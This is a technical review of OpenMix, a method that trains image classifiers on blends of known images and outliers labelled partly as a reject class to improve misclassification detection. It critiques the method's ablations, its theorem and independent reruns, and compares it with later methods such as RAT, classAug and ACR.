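The temperatures that Zhou and colleagues fitted after training suggest that focal loss leaves the network underconfident and inverse focal loss leaves it overconfident, although they describe the effects the other way round. The fitted temperatures were below 1 for focal loss, which raises confidence, and above 1 for inverse focal loss, which lowers it.

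The low ECE of the capped loss does not show that it would help detect errors. Because the capped loss also reduces accuracy, it would need a higher failure AUROC than ordinary training to reach the same AUGRC. If the ordinary ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 had a failure AUROC of 90%, the capped loss would need about 94.5%. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues provides more direct evidence for weighting by confidence, because the AURC-weighted loss lowered the AURC.

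## How OpenMix trains on mixed outliers

OpenMix combines the extra images of outlier exposure with the blending of mixup. It blends a known-class image with an outlier and labels the result partly as the known class and partly as a new reject class. Zhu and colleagues developed it from outlier exposure by dropping the uniform target, which they blamed for the worse ranking, and moving the outliers closer to the images that a classifier gets wrong.

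The best extra training images would be ones the network misclassifies, but a network that fits its training set almost perfectly leaves very few of these. An outlier, such as a photograph of a bicycle, is a poor substitute for a hard photograph of a child because it looks nothing like one. OpenMix therefore blends outliers with training images, so a bicycle mixed with a child still looks at least partly like a child.

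### The training step

For a problem with $K$ known classes, the network gets $K+1$ outputs, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has eleven. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set (128 in the CIFAR experiments).
2. Draw the same number of outliers from a collection that contains none of the known classes.
3. Pair each labelled image $x$ with an outlier $\tilde{x}$, draw a weight $\lambda$ from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, and blend the two into $\check{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde{x}$.
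4. Label the blend with $\lambda$ for the known class $y$ and $1-\lambda$ for the reject class, number $K+1$.
5. Add the cross-entropy on the blends to the ordinary loss on the clean images and update the network.

The total loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\left[-\lambda\ln p_y(\check{x}) - (1-\lambda)\ln p_{K+1}(\check{x})\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the blends. Zhu and colleagues used 1 on CIFAR and 0.5 on ImageNet.

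Mixing weights drawn from Beta(10, 10) average one half, and about 95% of them fall between 0.29 and 0.71. Both images are therefore visible in nearly every blend, unlike in most blends from standard mixup. The network also trains on every clean photograph with its full label, as in RegMixup.

Each step handles twice as many images as ordinary training, which roughly doubles the computation. Over 200 epochs of 50,000 training images, the method draws 10 million outliers. If the collection holds 300,000, each outlier is used about 33 times, usually mixed with a different training image and at a different weight.

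### The loss on one blend

Suppose the classifier for adults, children and dogs trains on a photograph of a dog with a weight of 0.6 and a bicycle with a weight of 0.4. The label is 0.6 for dog, 0.4 for reject and 0 for adult and child, so the loss is

$$-0.6\ln p_{\text{dog}} - 0.4\ln p_{\text{reject}}.$$

A network that assigns probability 0.90 to dog and 0.05 to reject has a loss of 1.26, of which 1.20 comes from the reject term. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 when the two probabilities match the label. At 0.90 and 0.05, the slope of the loss is 0.30 with respect to the dog logit and −0.35 with respect to the reject logit, so training lowers the dog logit and raises the reject logit.

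A uniform target would spread the 0.4 evenly over the three known classes, giving 0.733 for dog and 0.133 each for adult and child. This is label smoothing with a strength of 0.4, applied to a blended image. It would train the network to assign a 13% chance of "adult" to a dog with a bicycle over it. With the reject class, the targets for adult and child stay at zero, and the 0.4 goes to a class that no ordinary test image belongs to.

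The difference also shows up in an idealised network with unlimited data. Let $w$ be the weight of clean images relative to blends at $x$, as in the formula for outlier exposure, and let $\bar{\lambda}$ be the average weight of the known image among the blends that look like $x$. If those blends point to the known classes in the same proportions as the clean images do, the loss is lowest at

$$p_k(x) = P(k \mid x)\left[w + (1-w)\bar{\lambda}\right], \qquad p_{K+1}(x) = (1-w)(1-\bar{\lambda}).$$

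The probabilities of all the known classes shrink by the same factor, so their ratios do not change. Outlier exposure instead adds the same amount to the probability of every class, which moves the ratios closer to one.

### What the confidence score is at test time

At test time the network predicts the most probable of the $K$ known classes and uses that probability as its confidence. Zhu and colleagues call this the ordinary MSP, but they do not say whether the softmax still includes the reject logit. They say that only the original classes count at test time, which suggests dropping the reject logit before the softmax. However, their formula takes the largest of the first $K$ entries of the network's output, which has $K+1$ entries during training.

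The predicted class is the same either way, but the two confidences differ by a factor that depends on the image:

$$\text{MSP over } K+1 = (1 - p_{K+1}) \times \text{MSP over } K.$$

That factor can reverse the order of two predictions. The child in the suit, wrongly classified as an adult, had logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the correctly classified adult in a swimming costume had logits of 2, 1.5 and 1. If the reject class now gets a logit of 4 for the child and −1 for the adult, the scores are:

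| Image | Prediction | MSP over 3 classes | MSP over 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in a suit | wrong | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Adult in a swimming costume | right | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Here the reject logit corrects the ranking, but it can also make a correct ranking wrong. Suppose the idealised network is given an image that is 90% likely to be an adult but looks enough like a blend that $w$ and $\bar{\lambda}$ are both 0.5. Its MSP is 0.90 over the known classes and 0.675 with the reject class included. A second image that is 70% likely to be an adult and looks nothing like a blend scores 0.70 either way, so including the reject class wrongly ranks it above the first.

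Keeping the reject logit therefore helps if the reject class responds to images that are hard to classify, but hurts if it responds to images that merely look unusual. Anyone reproducing the method should check this detail in the published code before comparing results.

### Testing the two changes separately

Zhu and colleagues tested each change separately by training ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. One version added the reject class and used unblended outliers. The other used only blending and divided the outlier's share of the label equally among the known classes. AURC and AUGRC are again multiplied by 1,000, and AUGRC is calculated from its formula.

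| Training | AURC | Failure AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MSP) | 9.52 | 90.13 | 43.33 | 94.30 | 6.9 |
| Reject class only | 9.55 | 91.15 | 40.03 | 94.02 | 6.8 |
| Blending with uniform labels | 12.38 | 87.13 | 61.83 | 93.84 | 9.3 |
| Both (OpenMix) | 6.31 | 92.09 | 39.63 | 94.98 | 5.0 |

The reject class alone raised failure AUROC by 1.0 point, about half of the full method's gain, but a small loss of accuracy cancelled this out and left AURC unchanged. It also accounted for roughly half or more of the gain in failure AUROC with the WRN on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet110 and DenseNet on CIFAR-100, but it slightly lowered failure AUROC with DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and the WRN on CIFAR-100.

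With the reject class, accuracy dropped on CIFAR-10 as it had on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem in object detection, where a network finds and names the objects in a picture. When artificial outliers were treated as an extra class, the network classified known objects less well and did not detect unknown ones any better than with the loss proposed in that work.

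Blending with uniform labels worsened the confidence ranking of clean test images in all six combinations of dataset and network. It lowered failure AUROC by 2 to 5 points and raised AURC. The outlier is plainly visible in most of these blends, which suggests that soft labels can do damage even when the image contains a clear reason for lower confidence.

Each change alone lowered accuracy, but combining them raised it. Zhu and colleagues describe the two parts as complementary but do not explain the effect on accuracy. The experiment also lacks a version that blends two known images and assigns part of the label to the reject class, so it does not show how much of the benefit depends on outliers and how much would come from adding a reject class to RegMixup.

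### How strong the blends should be

With the Beta parameter $\alpha$ at 0.1, most blends are almost entirely one image or the other, while at 20 most weights lie close to one half. Zhu and colleagues tried six values with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10:

| $\alpha$ | AURC | Failure AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No OpenMix | 9.52 | 90.13 | 43.33 | 94.30 | 6.9 |
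| 0.1 | 9.30 | 92.04 | 46.69 | 92.76 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.56 | 91.87 | 44.20 | 94.00 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 6.58 | 92.19 | 39.17 | 94.59 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 92.46 | 37.44 | 94.89 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.31 | 92.09 | 39.63 | 94.98 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 5.96 | 92.45 | 35.70 | 95.12 | 4.7 |

The OpenMix paper concludes that strong blends work best because weak ones produce too few uncertain training images. The results support the use of strong blends more than they support this explanation. Failure AUROC is about 92% at every setting, including 0.1, while accuracy rises from 92.8% to 95.1%. Stronger blends therefore seem to help mainly by making the classifier more accurate, although FPR95 also improves, falling by 11 points between the weakest and strongest settings.

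With a setting of 0.1, AURC is slightly better than with ordinary training, but AUGRC is clearly worse because the network makes more errors overall. From 1 upwards, the exact value hardly matters. A setting of 20 beats the default of 10 on all four reported measures, though the difference in AURC is smaller than the variation between runs.

Raising $\lambda$ also brings the blends closer to the known images. When Zhu and colleagues brought them closer, the benefit first grew and then shrank. Some decline is unavoidable, because a blend with $\lambda = 1$ is the original image with its original label.

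### Noise, natural images and counterexamples

The outliers can also be artificial images. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues replaced the random natural images with Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (in which every value is one of two extremes) or blobs (computer-generated shapes with sharp edges). They also tried images from CIFAR-100. Even Gaussian noise improved notably on ordinary training, but natural images worked better.

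This fits poorly with the method's original motivation, which Zhu and colleagues took from cognitive science research on how people test a conclusion by recalling counterexamples. In their account, an outlier that contains a suit but no adult, such as a suit on a hanger, would teach the network that a suit does not prove an adult is present. Gaussian noise contains no such counterexamples. A dog blended with noise is just a degraded picture of a dog, and its label teaches the network to be less certain when the evidence is weak. Counterexamples may account for some of the additional benefit of natural images, but natural images also differ from noise in texture, colour and variety, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

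*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which concerns classifiers that combine several kinds of input, criticises OpenMix for depending on large outlier collections that are often impractical or unavailable. Noise can be generated in any amount, so someone without a suitable collection could still get part of OpenMix's benefit by using noise instead.

### Other ways to blend

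Pixel-by-pixel averaging is only one way to combine two images. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and sets the label by area. Manifold Mixup blends the features inside the network instead of the pixels. Zhu and colleagues tried both with ResNet110:

| Blending method | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-10 failure AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 AURC | CIFAR-100 failure AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
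|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 6.31 | 92.09 | 94.98 | 73.84 | 85.83 | 75.77 |
| CutMix | 6.74 | 93.45 | 93.73 | 76.28 | 86.49 | 74.15 |
| Manifold Mixup | 5.67 | 92.46 | 95.21 | 71.71 | 85.83 | 76.13 |

Manifold Mixup did slightly better on all of these figures except failure AUROC on CIFAR-100, where it tied. CutMix ranked errors better than plain mixup, but its accuracy was lower and its AURC higher with all three networks on both datasets. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, its AURC averaged 68.8, above the 66.1 of ordinary training, although the runs varied widely. Zhu and colleagues call CutMix comparable to mixup, which is fair for the ranking but overstates the classifier's overall performance.

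### The low-density explanation

Zhu and colleagues attribute OpenMix's success to where the training images fall in the network's feature space. Ordinary training with one-hot labels pulls each image towards the cluster for its class. Few images land around and between the clusters, so the network gets little training in assigning probabilities there and can be overconfident about test images that fall in those regions. Blends of known images and outliers land in these low-density regions, and their soft labels train the network to be less confident there.

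Two observations support this, though neither is strong evidence. Feature space uniformity rose with OpenMix and fell with outlier exposure, but this is again only a correlation. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the features also showed misclassified images mostly in sparse regions, but t-SNE does not reliably preserve density.

Another difficulty is that errors can lie away from the blends OpenMix trains on. The child in the suit is a mistake between two known classes, so the network may well place the image between the clusters for adults and children. OpenMix never blends an adult with a child, only a known class with outliers, so the low confidence learned from its blends would have to carry over to the boundary between known classes. This might happen if the network learns a general rule that weak evidence for a class means low confidence, but the density of training images does not establish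 that the network generalises this way.

### What the theorem proves

The supplement to the OpenMix paper offers a mathematical justification. Zhu and colleagues assume that the images of one known class follow a Gaussian distribution $f$ centred at zero with covariance $\Sigma$. The blends follow two Gaussians of the same shape, one shifted by $\mu$ and the other by $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is one standard deviation long. The paper prints the first of these twice, but the proof requires opposite shifts. Half of the new training data comes from the original class and half from the blends:

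$$f_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{N}(-\mu, \Sigma), \qquad \bar{f} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f + f_{\text{mix}}\right).$$

The theorem states that $\bar{f}$ is greater than $f$ everywhere beyond 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, measured along the direction of the shift.

The proof is short. If $t$ is the distance from the centre in standard deviations along that direction, dividing one density by the other gives

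$$\frac{f_{\text{mix}}}{f} = e^{-1/2}\cosh t, \qquad \cosh t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{t} + e^{-t}\right).$$

The ratio is 0.61 at the centre, grows with distance, and passes 1 at about 1.09 standard deviations, so the stated bound of 1.5 is safe. In one dimension, the density at the centre falls from 0.399 to 0.320. At two standard deviations it rises from 0.054 to 0.089, and at three it is about 3.6 times as high as before.

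The theorem confirms that moving half of the data outwards makes the tails denser and the middle thinner. Most ways of spreading out a distribution have this effect, and the proof doesn't rely on any property specific to outliers.

The assumption about the shape of the blends is also doubtful, because averaging two independent images reduces their variance. If the outliers formed two groups with the same spread as the class, centred two standard deviations away on either side, equal-weight blends would be centred one standard deviation out, as the theorem assumes, but with only half the class's variance. The density would then rise only between about 0.8 and 3.1 standard deviations from the class centre and would fall further out. More varied outliers would produce wider blends, so the result for real images depends on the outlier collection.

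### What remains unproved

The theorem doesn't involve labels, a network or a second class, so it cannot show that misclassified images receive lower confidence. That would require the errors to fall in the regions that gained density, and the network to lower its confidence on them more than on nearby correct predictions. Under the theorem's Gaussian assumption, about 13% of the class's ordinary images lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean along the chosen direction. If the network classifies most of them correctly, lowering confidence throughout that region could make the ranking worse.

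In the test of the two separate changes, blending with uniform labels raised AURC from 9.52 to 12.38, while OpenMix lowered it to 6.31. The theorem, which leaves out the labels, applies equally to both because they use the same kind of blended images. Extra density in the tails of the input distribution is therefore not enough to lower AURC. The low-density explanation could still hold if the labels shape the feature space and only the reject class spreads the features out in the right way, but the theorem concerns a fixed distribution and does not cover how labels change features.

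A more direct check would be to compare the probability of the reject class on misclassified and correctly classified ordinary test images. If a network trained with OpenMix has learned to recognise doubtful evidence, that probability should be higher for the misclassified images, even when both have the same MSP over the known classes. Zhu and colleagues do not report this probability, although any network trained with OpenMix computes the reject logit.

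## What OpenMix gains, and later methods that synthesise errors

In the main tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, OpenMix had the best average AURC, failure AUROC and FPR95 on every network. But much of its advantage came from making fewer errors rather than ranking them better. Other teams that reran it found less consistent gains. Later methods try to produce error-like training examples without using a collection of outliers.

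### Results on CIFAR

Zhu and colleagues compared OpenMix with ordinary training, standard mixup and RegMixup. They trained each network three times and used the MSP as the confidence score. In table cells with two values, the first is for ordinary training and the second is for OpenMix.

| Dataset and network | AUROC, ordinary (%) | AUROC, mixup (%) | AUROC, RegMixup (%) | AUROC, OpenMix (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
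|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 86.21 | 89.40 | 92.09 | 43.33 → 39.63 | 94.30 → 94.98 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 93.14 | 90.79 | 92.31 | 94.81 | 30.15 → 22.08 | 95.91 → 97.16 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 89.87 | 92.02 | 93.57 | 38.64 → 33.57 | 94.78 → 95.51 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 84.60 | 84.80 | 85.83 | 65.65 → 64.22 | 73.30 → 75.77 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 88.50 | 87.61 | 88.33 | 89.06 | 56.64 → 55.00 | 80.76 → 82.63 |
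| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 86.09 | 87.14 | 87.45 | 62.79 → 62.22 | 76.96 → 78.97 |

OpenMix reduced FPR95 most for the WRN on CIFAR-10. That network also made fewer errors with OpenMix, so at a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, about 63 errors per 10,000 images would pass, compared with 98 to 123 for the other three kinds of training.

The other gains are smaller. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points, about as much as it varied between runs. Failure AUROC rose by more than its variation between runs for ResNet110 and DenseNet on CIFAR-100, but the gain for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 was well within that variation.

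The OpenMix paper plots accuracy against the share of images rejected. OpenMix was more accurate than ordinary training at every rejection rate shown, while mixup and RegMixup were better at some rates and worse at others. OpenMix is therefore safer for a user who has not yet decided how many predictions to reject.

### How much of the gain is accuracy

OpenMix raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) warn that a more accurate classifier gets a lower AURC even if it ranks its predictions no better. The AUGRC formula can separate the effect of accuracy from that of ranking. The values below are calculated from Zhu and colleagues' mean results and multiplied by 1,000. The "accuracy alone" column combines OpenMix's accuracy with the failure AUROC of ordinary training.

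| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Accuracy alone | RegMixup | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 65.2 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 36.4 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 51.0 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Higher accuracy accounts for about half of the improvement for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 and for 73% to 86% in the other five cases. The split depends somewhat on whether the calculation changes accuracy or ranking first. For the WRN on CIFAR-10, better ranking accounts for 27% of the improvement if accuracy changes first and 39% if ranking changes first.

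Fewer errors can help a user as much as better-ranked ones. But if OpenMix's main benefit is higher accuracy, a method that needs no outliers might provide it too. RegMixup, one such method, achieved 75% to 93% of OpenMix's AUGRC improvement on CIFAR-100, but only about a third to just over half of it on CIFAR-10. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), RegMixup raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.32% to 79.35%, while standard mixup raised it to 78.47%.

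OpenMix's one clear advantage over RegMixup is its failure AUROC, which was higher in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100. The case for collecting outliers is therefore much stronger on CIFAR-10, at least with these networks.

### The cost in data and computation

The 300,000 outliers for CIFAR are six times as many as the training images, and someone has to remove every one that shows a known class. This is easy enough when the classes are ten common animals and vehicles, but it would be much harder for a hospital whose unlabelled scans may contain the diseases the classifier has to recognise.

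Like OpenMix, RegMixup trains on a clean batch and a blended batch at each step, so the two methods need about the same amount of computation. RegMixup is therefore a fairer comparison than ordinary training, which processes half as many images over the same 200 epochs. After training, OpenMix needs almost no extra computation per prediction, because it adds only one output to the network.

### Results taken from other papers

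Zhu and colleagues trained the networks in the main CIFAR table themselves, but most of the results in a second table, for an older network called VGG-16, come from an earlier paper on TCP. In TCP, a second network learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Zhu and colleagues used VGG-16 to compare OpenMix with TCP because TCP needs training images that the classifier gets wrong, and the newer networks misclassify too few. The borrowed results are those for TCP, the plain MSP, Monte Carlo dropout and a score called TrustScore.

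AURC on CIFAR-100 (multiplied by 1,000) was 113.2 for the plain MSP, 108.5 for TCP and 73.4 for OpenMix. However, the gap between AURC and E-AURC implies an accuracy of about 67% for the borrowed networks and 74% for the OpenMix ones. OpenMix raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only about 2 to 2.5 points on the three networks in the main table, so the seven-point difference probably also reflects other changes in training. TCP's failure AUROC was 87.17%, close to OpenMix's 87.47%. This table is weak evidence that OpenMix ranks errors better than TCP.

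### Unbalanced and corrupted images

Real training sets often have many examples of some classes and few of others. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenMix under this imbalance, using versions of CIFAR in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, for example 5,000 against 50. They trained a ResNet-32 with OpenMix added to LA and VS, two existing methods for unbalanced data.

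For the corrupted-image tests, Zhu and colleagues trained on clean images and tested on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. They report averages over all 75 combinations. The table gives the result without OpenMix first. The results with VS were similar to those with LA.

| Test and network | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC |
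|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 with LA | 79.02 → 83.60 | 84.52 → 87.21 | 62.1 → 38.1 |
| Unbalanced CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 with LA | 41.69 → 46.52 | 78.46 → 81.22 | 347.4 → 284.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet110 | 72.27 → 82.03 | 79.92 → 84.98 | 154.6 → 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN | 75.57 → 88.33 | 83.34 → 90.38 | 120.4 → 27.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, DenseNet | 71.08 → 81.38 | 81.82 → 85.62 | 154.7 → 71.9 |
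| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet110 | 45.27 → 50.61 | 77.39 → 78.56 | 356.9 → 303.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WRN | 51.38 → 62.09 | 79.70 → 84.05 | 299.8 → 176.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, DenseNet | 44.92 → 51.29 | 75.86 → 79.00 | 376.4 → 299.7 |

OpenMix's improvements in AURC are large, but so are its improvements in accuracy. It more than halved the WRN's errors on CIFAR-10-C. When the AUGRC formula is applied to the WRN's average results, AUGRC falls from 60.6 to 16.7, and the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered it to 24.0. This split is rough, because the formula is not linear and the results are averages over very different kinds of corruption. On unbalanced CIFAR-10, accuracy also accounts for nearly four fifths of the improvement over LA.

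The ranking also improved, in most of these tests by more than it did on clean images. At the highest severity, failure AUROC for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10-C rose from 73.28% to 80.44%. A plausible reason is that blending a photograph with an outlier resembles damaging it, so the network has already trained on degraded pictures. If so, RegMixup might provide much of the same benefit, but Zhu and colleagues did not include it in the corruption tests.

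CRL trains confidence to match how often the network has classified each image correctly. On CIFAR-100-C with ResNet110, it had a slightly higher failure AUROC than OpenMix, 79.00% against 78.56%, but lower accuracy.

A further comparison, with seven other methods on unbalanced data, also uses results from another paper. Zhu and colleagues say the setup was the same, so this comparison may be fairer than the VGG-16 one.

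### ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues tested OpenMix on random sets of 100, 200 and 500 ImageNet classes. For each set, they used an equal number of other ImageNet classes as outliers and trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. OpenMix improved error detection in all three settings.

This design uses 500 ImageNet classes as known classes and the other 500 as outliers, so it cannot test OpenMix on the full 1,000-class task. It also gives OpenMix unusually suitable outliers, because they come from the same source as the training images and differ mainly in what they show. A company with its own product photographs would rarely have a second set that matched them so well.

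### Independent reruns on images

The most informative rerun of OpenMix is in *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025), which compares it with the paper's own method, Radius Aware Training (RAT). The ImageNet test used 1.8 million photographs of places as outliers. All the results below use a softmax-based score, and the AUGRC values are again calculated from the formula.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC | AUGRC |
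|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN | Ordinary | 97.55 | 89.80 | 4.43 | 2.7 |
| | RegMixup | 97.36 | 91.57 | 3.09 | 2.5 |
| | OpenMix | 97.12 | 95.48 | 2.01 | 1.7 |
| | RAT | 97.60 | 93.73 | 2.36 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | Ordinary | 96.40 | 92.38 | 5.09 | 3.3 |
| | RegMixup | 95.38 | 91.29 | 6.16 | 4.9 |
| | OpenMix | 95.39 | 92.08 | 5.96 | 4.5 |
| | RAT | 95.68 | 94.12 | 3.77 | 3.4 |
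| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.20 | 86.44 | 69.69 | 52.9 |
| | OpenMix | 76.98 | 86.74 | 65.53 | 50.0 |
| | RAT | 77.29 | 86.79 | 64.99 | 49.0 |

The WRN result is better evidence for OpenMix than the original result. Failure AUROC rose by almost 6 points even though accuracy fell slightly, so the improvement must come from ranking.

With ResNet110, OpenMix was worse than ordinary training on accuracy, AURC and AUGRC, and slightly worse on failure AUROC. The ordinary network's accuracy was 2.1 points higher than in the OpenMix paper, while the networks trained with OpenMix, RegMixup and mixup came within half a point of their original accuracies. Yan and Weng may have trained the ordinary network with a better recipe, which would make the comparison unfair to OpenMix. It is equally possible that the original baseline was weak. In either case, the training recipe can affect results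 as much as the method does.

OpenMix still had one advantage on ResNet110, a lower FPR95. Yan and Weng define FPR95 as the share of correct predictions the system rejects to catch 95% of the errors. It fell from 38.2% to 28.8%, although the baseline varied by almost 9 points. With the WRN, it fell from 58.7% to 12.2%. These values are not comparable with those in the OpenMix paper, which treats correct predictions as the positive class.

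On ImageNet, OpenMix brought only a small gain despite using 1.8 million extra photographs. Failure AUROC rose by 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for OpenMix, and higher accuracy explains about four fifths of the fall in AUGRC.

The reported variation probably understates the uncertainty. Yan and Weng repeated the experiment with three random splits of the test images into tuning and test sets. They report no variation in accuracy, which suggests that they trained each network only once.

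### Independent reruns on video

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* includes a rerun of OpenMix on action recognition, in which a network has to name the activity in a short clip. The network combines the video with its optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames. The paper proposes its own method, Adaptive Confidence Regularization (ACR), and tests it on the same four datasets:

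| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary (%) | AUROC, OpenMix (%) | AUROC, ACR (%) | AUGRC, ordinary | AUGRC, OpenMix | AUGRC, ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 88.28 | 90.13 | 92.02 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 76.52 | 78.46 | 79.27 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.4 |
| HAC | 89.27 | 87.51 | 91.48 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 22.4 |
| Kinetics-600 | 87.33 | 87.69 | 88.99 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 33.8 |

OpenMix improved AUGRC on two datasets and made it slightly worse on the other two. Its best result was on HMDB51, but that gain did not hold with lighter encoders for the video and optical flow. With those encoders, failure AUROC rose only from 88.17% to 88.30%, while accuracy fell by 1.1 points and AURC got worse.

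The HAC results deserve little weight. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 218 clips, which would mean that the ordinary network made only 39 errors and OpenMix 37. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs for any of these results.

The original paper gives the impression that OpenMix improves every network. The two reruns contradict that, but they do not refute OpenMix. Both come from teams with a rival method, who had less reason to tune OpenMix than their own.

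### Blends of known classes and generated images

OpenMix never trains on blends of two known classes, such as an adult and a child.

In 2023, Zhu, Zhang, Wang and Liu presented classAug, which blends images of different known classes and treats the results as new classes. In the three-class example, the new classes could be adult–child, adult–dog and child–dog. Standard mixup would label an equal blend of an adult and a child as half of each. ClassAug instead gives the blend its own class, so the network has to recognise that it is neither an ordinary adult nor an ordinary child. The two images need similar weights, because a blend that is 95% adult looks like an adult.

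If ClassAug forms a separate class from every pair of known classes, it adds 45 classes when there are 10 known ones and 4,950 when there are 100, whereas OpenMix adds only one. But ClassAug needs no outside images, and it places its blends between known classes, where many errors occur.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the feature space uniformity of a network trained with classAug and report that the result fits their account of misclassification detection. As with OpenMix, this is a correlation, so it does not show whether the new classes improve the ranking or the accuracy.

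Another option is to generate the additional images, as Cheng, Zhu and colleagues did in *Breaking the Limits of Reliable Prediction via Generated Data* (2024). *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* lists both their work and OpenMix among methods that train a network on synthetic failures.

If a generator can produce images of a requested class, each image comes with a label and researchers don't have to search for outliers. However, the label's reliability depends on how well the image shows that class, and a larger training set is likely to raise accuracy anyway. A test would need to compare generated images with the same number of real ones and report failure AUROC as well as AURC.

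### Small changes to training images

RAT makes its extra examples by changing the training images very slightly. For each image, it calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. It then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss if the network classifies the image correctly, or in the direction that lowers the loss if the network is wrong. The network trains on both the original and the altered image with the original label.

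Yan and Weng want to make correct predictions harder to overturn with a small change to the image, and wrong predictions easier. In the example, a very slight change to every pixel should change the prediction for the child in the suit from "adult" to "child", but should not change the prediction for an ordinary adult.

The RAT paper's control experiments cast doubt on this explanation. With the WRN on CIFAR-10, they scored each prediction by the smallest pixel change that would overturn it. Failure AUROC was 92.6% after ordinary training and 95.9% with RAT. Altering every image to raise its loss, whether the prediction was right or wrong, gave 95.5%, and altering every image to lower its loss gave 95.0%. These three versions differed by less than 1 point, about as much as their standard deviations, and all beat ordinary training by at least 2.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems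 to come from training on slightly altered images of any kind, and it is unclear whether treating right and wrong predictions differently adds anything.

RAT also has few errors to train on when a network fits its training set almost perfectly, so late in training it applies its treatment for correct predictions to nearly every image.

With ResNet110, RAT had a better AURC than ordinary training (3.77 against 5.09), but its AUGRC was no better because its accuracy was lower.

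### Unusual images in the training set

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses images already in the training set as doubtful examples. One example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". Training with the usual loss pushes the network towards near-certainty on such images, even though this one could also be labelled "human".

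Their method stores the mean and variance of each image's features for up to 20,000 correctly classified images. A new image counts as unusual if its mean and variance are far from all the stored ones. The method then adjusts LogitNorm, which gives every image's logit vector the same length, by letting the length vary between 10 and 100. More unusual images get longer vectors.

Once the labelled class is ahead, a longer logit vector lowers the loss. Suppose there are two classes and the labelled one leads by 0.05 when the vector is scaled to length 1. At length 10 the loss is 0.47, so training keeps widening that lead, but at length 100 the loss is only 0.007, and training leaves the two classes nearly tied. The confidence score at test time depends only on the vector's direction.

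Liu and colleagues report an AURC on CIFAR-100 more than 5% lower than that of the previous best method. Higher accuracy alone could produce a gain of this size. For the ordinary ResNet110 in the OpenMix paper, one extra percentage point of accuracy would lower the AUGRC by about 5% with no change in failure AUROC.

### Adaptive Confidence Regularization

ACR is for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as video and sound. It creates its examples inside the network, where each modality has become a list of numbers. It swaps between 32 and 256 neighbouring numbers from the video features with the same quantity from the other modality. It then moves part of the label to an extra outlier class, in proportion to how many numbers it swapped. If a clip shows running and ACR swaps 64 of the maximum 256 numbers, the label becomes 0.75 for running and 0.25 for the outlier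 class. As in OpenMix, the outlier class is ignored at test time.

The examples imitate one kind of failure, in which the modalities disagree. They take very little computation to make because the network has already computed the features.

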